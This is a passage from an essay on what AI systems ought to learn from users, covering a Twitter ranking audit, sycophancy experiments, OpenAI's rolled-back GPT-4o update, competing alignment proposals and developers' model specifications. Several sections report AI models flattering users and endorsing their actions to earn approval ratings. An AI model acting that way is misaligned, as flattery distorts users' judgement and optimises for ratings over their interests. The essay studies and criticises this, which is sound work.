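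Overall, readers rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

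Behaviour and stated preferences roughly agree for tweets in general, which is some evidence in favour of learning from engagement, but they conflict for political tweets. The study doesn't show which is the better guide to welfare. Someone may say she wants fewer political arguments and still get something valuable from them.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted, out of roughly twenty they had read. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. With only twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few polite ones from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties between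 equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. The new feed satisfied stated preferences equally well, because it differed only where the reader was indifferent.

The audit compared feeds at a single time, so it could not show whether the algorithm had changed anyone's preferences. Some evidence suggests that ranking affects attitudes less than critics fear. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and others, which tested the effects of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms for up to three months and found no significant change in how people felt about their political opponents. That study could not measure slower effects, such as people learning to write the kinds of posts an algorithm promotes.

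### Approval of flattering advice

Asking people directly does not solve the problem if they approve of advice that distorts their judgement. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

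They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own past and discussed it with a supportive or critical version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Participants answered questions on seven-point scales. The estimated effects of receiving support instead of criticism were:

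| | First imagined dispute experiment | Second imagined dispute experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read support. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but it influenced them just as much.

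This is the best evidence here that a single answer from a system can both change what people want to do and earn high ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings would score the supportive reply higher, and the gap might grow over time if users who received support came back more often.

The comparison does not show how much of the effect came from flattery. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report telling the critical version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Harsh criticism may therefore have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as support.

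The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they apologised or what they thought of the advice a month later. An apology might mainly benefit the other person, so a participant who decided against one was not necessarily worse off. The results therefore show a gap between approval and good judgement more clearly than a gap between satisfaction and welfare.

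OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case, an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT encourage users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the positive results from users. It finished the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

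OpenAI thinks its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. Since it changed several things at once and published no figures on the ratings, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The later judgement against the agreeable version was also mainly the company's, and some users may have gone on liking that version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

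The episode also gives some support to learning from users. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings from a brief trial did not reveal the problem, but user feedback helped expose it within days of the wider release.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to comparing approval with regret. It examines real conversations for signs that an AI system could undermine a user's control over her own beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was lower where there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, and users often expressed regret in those conversations.

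People may therefore approve of such advice until they see its results, and then rate it lower. But regret was often one of the signs used to identify the second group of conversations, so their lower ratings are not surprising. Someone who never noticed the distortion would have had nothing to regret. The study also compares different conversations rather than the same person's opinion at two times.

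### When a change of mind is an improvement

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that a system that never influences what people want is neither possible nor desirable. Even asking people what they prefer can affect the answer. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the two figures give the same information. Schools deliberately try to make children fairer and more self-controlled, and health services try to change smokers' desire to smoke. Avoiding all influence would be safest if every change in what people want were a harm, but few people think a school has failed its pupils if they leave with different preferences.

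AI systems can also change people's minds for the better. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is the reverse of Bob's case. A system that followed a committed conspiracy theorist's initial preferences might have to avoid such a conversation, and a rule against any influence would also forbid it.

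Someone still has to decide which changes are improvements. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, note that training a system on people's preferences does not necessarily help them to flourish. They also warn that it would be paternalistic for a system to steer users towards its designers' idea of a good life, and they distinguish this from guidance that users have authorised. On a good day, Diana might tell the trainer to ignore her protests on a bad one. She would then have chosen the influence herself, which seems a better justification for it than the designer's opinion of exercise.

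Asking Diana after a month whether she is glad of the nudges would provide useful evidence, particularly if she knew how the trainer had influenced her. But later endorsement is not a sufficient test, because Bob and Alice would also say they were glad. The systems that changed them also changed the standards by which they judge the result.

Prior authorisation avoids this problem because the person gives it before the system has changed her. Alice, for example, clearly instructed her assistant in advance to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model cannot directly represent preferences about moving from one cognitive state to another, and suggest adding them. This would let the model represent Alice's request directly, but it wouldn't settle which requests to obey. After his conversion, Bob could make a request of the same form by asking the system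 to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later begged it to stop.

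## Proposals for what AI systems should learn instead

Alice and Bob can give a system the same kind of instruction, so the system needs another reason to obey one and not the other. More ordinary requests raise a similar problem. Suppose Nora, who is about to put her savings into a café, shows an AI assistant her business plan and asks it to tell her that everything will be fine. The plan leaves out a rent increase that would wipe out the profits. If the assistant reassures her, she will rate the reply 9 out of 10, but a year later, when the café has closed, she will wish it had told her about the rent.

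An assistant trained only to earn high ratings will reassure her. Researchers have proposed several other aims for it. Most of these would lead it to mention the rent, but they are based on different ideas of what is good for her.

### Keeping preferences as the target

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell keeps satisfying human preferences as the goal but proposes that machines be uncertain about what those preferences are. A machine would treat people's behaviour as evidence of what they prefer, and defer to them when it might be wrong.

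One attraction of this proposal is that an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it assigns equal probability to an action being worth 10 or −8 to its owner. Acting without consulting her has an expected value of 1. If she knows the true value and can stop the machine, leaving the decision to her has an expected value of 5, because she will allow the action if it is worth 10 and prevent it if it is worth −8. A machine that assigned probability 1 to the action being good would calculate no benefit from letting her stop it.

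In Nora's case, the assistant might ask whether she wants encouragement or criticism. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she prefers encouragement, in which case encouragement is worth 9 to her and the truth is worth 4. There is a 30 per cent chance that she prefers the truth, in which case the truth is worth 8 and encouragement is worth 1. Encouraging her has an expected value of 6.6, and telling her the truth has an expected value of 5.2. Asking first and then doing what she prefers has an expected value of 8.7, minus any annoyance the question causes.

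But asking helps only if her answer is accurate, and Nora will say that she wants encouragement. If everyone in her position says so, whatever they prefer, her answer is no evidence of her preference, and the assistant encourages her. It might have evidence from other cases that people often regret being reassured about their savings. It would then have to decide whether Nora is mistaken now, in wanting encouragement, or will be mistaken in a year, if she regrets it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from their errors in pursuing it, even if we favour the simplest explanation. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

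In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a standard for identifying such mistakes, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". A very powerful AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agreed. He wanted to avoid making the moral errors of the present permanent, and to spare programmers from deciding what everybody should value.

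Applied to one person, this standard means the assistant should tell Nora about the rent, since a better-informed Nora would presumably want to know. Her regret a year later is only indirect evidence of this, because by then she knows the café failed. If the plan had been sound but a flood had closed the café, she might also wish someone had talked her out of it, even though there would have been nothing to warn her about.

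Many philosophers doubt that there is a single answer to what a fully informed person would want. Even if there is, Nora can't check the assistant's estimate of it. If she objects that she doesn't want to hear about the rent, the assistant can treat this as another sign that she is poorly informed. Later versions of the proposal, in which simulated selves vote on what to do, might improve the estimate but would not let the actual Nora contest it.

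### Adding limits and reasons

The "constructive alignment" of Kanwal and Tran gives a person's later judgement a smaller part. A system would estimate her well-being and try to raise it, but only in ways that respect limits on how it may change her. They call these limits meta-preferences and suggest five:

- The system should not create too much conflict between her short-term wants and her longer-term commitments.
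- She should not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she looks back on it.
- The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Each limit has a mathematical form. For the one about looking back, let *τ* be the course of events, including changes in her preferences and beliefs, and let θ_T be her preferences at the end. The system may choose a course of action only if

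*D*(*τ*; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where *D* measures how dissatisfied she then is and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers allow. Suppose that in a year Nora would rate the truth at 8 and the reassurance at 1, and that *D* is the difference. Reassuring her then gives a *D* of 7, so a limit of 3 rules it out.

The limit on false beliefs has a weaker effect. It stops the assistant from telling her that the plan is sound, but not from praising her courage and leaving out the rent, since that would not make her beliefs less accurate. Kanwal and Tran require only that the system not make errors worse, though they say it may also help correct them.

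The test of looking back has a familiar weakness, since Bob would be satisfied with his own conversion. Kanwal and Tran can rule out his conversion with the limit on influence, which compares how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed under some other policy. But designers have to choose that policy, which might be teaching by a human tutor for a teaching system, or doing very little for other systems. If an addict's preferences are compared with how they would develop if nobody intervened, the limit would protect her addiction. Kanwal and Tran agree that such cases may call for intervention.

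The framework does not determine which changes are improvements, as its proponents admit. It also aims at more than preference satisfaction, since its definition of well-being includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing." The proposal's main merit is that designers would have to state their limits openly, so that others could dispute them.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think that the data developers collect are too thin. A record of Nora's choice shows that she preferred reassurance but not why. In their example, someone who puts a career ahead of relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. They want systems to learn "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about, their reasons, and how their values support one another. For example, somebody might value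 honesty because it makes trust possible, or want to be healthy for her children's sake.

With such a model, the assistant could ask Nora why she wants a café. If she says she wants a secure income for her children, it could explain that the rent increase threatens that income. The standard of good here is the set of values she would give as reasons, which may differ from what she wants tonight.

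Edelman and colleagues make a good case that learning preferences is not more neutral, because developers have to choose which of endlessly many pairs of options to ask people about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, developers must already know that it helps to ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder.

However, somebody has to separate values from the other things that influence people's choices. Edelman and colleagues would separate values such as love, responsibility and community from tastes, fads and addictions by appealing to what most people would recognise as legitimate. This could misrepresent people with unusual lives, such as a hermit who cares about solitude as deeply as other people care about community. Nora's wish for encouragement might also be a value, if it comes from a lasting belief that people should face risks cheerfully.

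Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. They also argue that better models won't help much unless institutions change too, which is why they call the project "full-stack". For example, a user's wish for connection becomes a daily active user count at the company and quarterly revenue in the market. An assistant might understand Nora's reasons perfectly and still flatter her if its developer earned more when she kept chatting.

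### Replacing preferences as the target

Another option is to train AI systems to support people's flourishing directly. Laukkonen and colleagues take flourishing to include physical and mental health, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. They compare most safety research to a psychology that studies only illness. A system can avoid every harm on a list and still do little good, and developers who add to the list after each failure may always be responding to harms that have already happened. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that training systems to support flourishing would prevent problems such as flattery before they arise, much as positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms.

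An assistant of this kind would tell Nora about the rent because losing her savings could damage her health and her family life. It would probably also help her fix the plan. This possible harm is a more direct reason for honesty than a forecast of her future ratings, and it would apply even if she never found out why the café had failed.

Laukkonen and colleagues would let users choose a system's goals, and some could choose a system that simply follows instructions. This makes the proposal less paternalistic but less distinct from preference satisfaction. If Nora chose an agreeable assistant when she signed up, it should presumably reassure her. If she chose one that would challenge her, it puts the preference she had then ahead of the one she has tonight. In both cases, how much her flourishing counts depends on one of her preferences.

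In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that AI systems learn norms instead of preferences. They point out that raters usually don't report what they want for themselves. Developers ask them whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and they judge it by that standard, as a dog show judge might pick the best terrier without wanting to own one. On this view, preference training already teaches systems the norms of a role, and developers should adopt that aim openly.

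The role of a general-purpose system is that of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or pretend to know which option is best when the options are hard to compare. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate request, and refuses to help her harm other people. It would therefore tell Nora about the rent and leave the decision to her.

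When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its norms. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories, so adding up users' answers favours the model. But copyright holders could reasonably object, and a negotiated rule might give them a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people will find it easier to agree on rules than on a scale for comparing everybody's preferences. Companies have little incentive to build a machine that impartially maximises everyone's satisfaction, whereas self-interested parties can all gain from shared rules. This is an advantage because it is hard to find a common unit for measuring different people's preferences. A utilitarian could accept such rules too, if following them produced more welfare than trying to calculate it. But the rules would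 then be a means to the greatest total welfare, and somebody would still need an idea of welfare to judge whether the rules worked.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people might fail to agree, but think this is less of a problem than it seems. When a system has little effect on outsiders, each person can have her own version. In other cases, developers could use the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But a hypothetical agreement is as hard to observe as an informed preference, and the developer who estimates it has an interest in the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that oppressive social norms can lead people to want things that are bad for them. This is as much a reason to be careful about training systems on norms as it is a reason not to trust preferences.

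The assistant's role may also be unclear, because people use it as both an accountant and a friend, sometimes in one conversation. An accountant who failed to mention the rent would be negligent, but a friend might be right to say nothing on the night before the opening.

The proposals differ more clearly if Nora insists. Suppose she replies that she knows the plan has problems and doesn't want to discuss them tonight. Their likely responses are:

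| What the assistant aims at | What counts as good for Nora | What it does when she insists |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences, while uncertain about them | What she actually prefers | Encourages her, unless it has strong evidence that she will regret it |
| What she would want after reflection | What a better-informed Nora would want | Tells her anyway, if it predicts that she would want to know |
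| Her well-being, within limits on influence | Flourishing and satisfied preferences | Encourages her without false claims, unless she would regret it too much |
| Her values and the reasons for them | What she cares about and can explain | Mentions the rent if it threatens something she values |
| Her flourishing | Health, purpose, relationships and so on | Depends on what she has authorised |
| The norms of a good assistant | Norms that the people affected could accept | Encourages her but does not call the plan sound |

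### What developers tell their models

Developers' documents combine parts of several of these proposals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what a user immediately wants, her deeper goals, her unstated standards, her autonomy and her well-being, and to interpret her requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If she asks for a program to be fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then do as she asks.

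Claude should also give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user". It may let people rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection", as when someone asks for code and does not want to learn how to write it. Askell and colleagues appeal to humanity's accumulated wisdom for a general idea of what is good for people. According to that wisdom, flattery and manipulation are corrosive, and paternalism and moralising are disrespectful.

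OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A fifth value, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms.

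Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says the model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think, and may raise this with, for example, a user who is about to send an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". This answers the main practical objection to acting on informed preferences, because the model can use its prediction to decide what to mention while the user still decides what to do.

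Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a user's long-term welfare alongside her wishes, while OpenAI starts from what she intends and treats most other considerations as points to raise with her. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one its models should pursue independently, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get one without having to justify the business first.

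Under either document, a model would probably tell Nora about the rent and then help her with whatever she decided. The documents might differ if she explicitly asked for false reassurance. In March, OpenAI described truthfulness as a default that users could override only by explicit instruction. Askell and colleagues want Claude's care for users to be neither paternalistic nor dishonest, so Claude could hold back some criticism but could not call the plan sound.

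Neither company gives a formula for weighing a user's wishes against her welfare, so neither document gives a utilitarian a quantity to add up. Both leave the balance to the model's judgement and have to rely heavily on examples to guide it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Training may also fail to achieve the intentions that the documents describe. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time spent on its products, but acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec. If training rewards answers that users rate highly, a model may learn to reassure Nora regardless of its written rules, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 suggests.

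### Paternalism and trusting what people say

Any system that aims at something other than what users say they want may override them for their own good. This is more worrying in an AI system than in an overprotective friend. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, so one company's mistaken idea of a good life could push many people in the same direction. People can argue with a friend, but they may never notice that an assistant has steered them away from an option. A firm that profits when people use its assistant could also easily persuade itself that frequent users are flourishing.

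A preference theorist can add that Nora probably knows things the assistant doesn't. Perhaps her accountant went through the rent with her yesterday, or her landlord is her brother and has promised not to raise it. Her words are also the evidence she controls most. If the assistant acts on what she says and gets it wrong, she can correct it, but she can't correct an estimate of what she would want after reflection. Smart and colleagues warn that people may lose other ways to contest a system's values as researchers replace human raters with AI models. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy is meant to prevent this kind of substitution.

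Even an accurate system could often interfere without good reason. Suppose 1,000 people ask only for encouragement, and 100 of them would later wish they had heard the truth. If an assistant identifies 90 of those 100 but also wrongly picks out 180 of the other 900, it will give unwanted criticism to two people for every one it helps.

That might still be worthwhile, because an unwanted warning usually does much less harm than a lost fortune. If an unwanted warning does 1 unit of harm and a missing one does 20, the assistant causes 180 units of harm and prevents 1,800. Most people would accept that comparison, but it doesn't follow from anything the 1,000 people said, so a preference theorist who relies only on their words can't use it.

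Trusting what people say also doesn't settle which of their statements to trust when they conflict. Nora asks for reassurance tonight, but in a year she will want to know why nobody warned her. The assistant has a practical reason to go by what she says now, because it has to answer tonight, but that doesn't show that her present wish is the better guide to her welfare.

The charge of paternalism is strongest against hidden steering. If an assistant described the restaurant trade so gloomily that Nora lost interest in it, she might be grateful afterwards, but she would have lost the chance to decide for herself. Telling her about the rent leaves the decision with her, just as warning the man about to cross an unsafe bridge, in Mill's example, leaves the decision with him. False reassurance would undermine her choice more than the unwelcome truth would, because she would sign the lease without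 knowing what she was agreeing to.

The hardest cases for candour involve people who have thought about it and would rather not know, like a patient who asks her doctor not to tell her how long she has to live. An assistant that tells her anyway overrides a considered choice about her own life. The assistant could tell Nora that it has noticed something she may want to know before she signs, and let her choose whether to hear it. She will guess that the news is bad and lose some of the comfort she asked for, but this seems justified because it keeps the decision hers. But if half of the savings belong to her husband, her wish not to hear about the rent can't settle the matter, because he could lose his money too.
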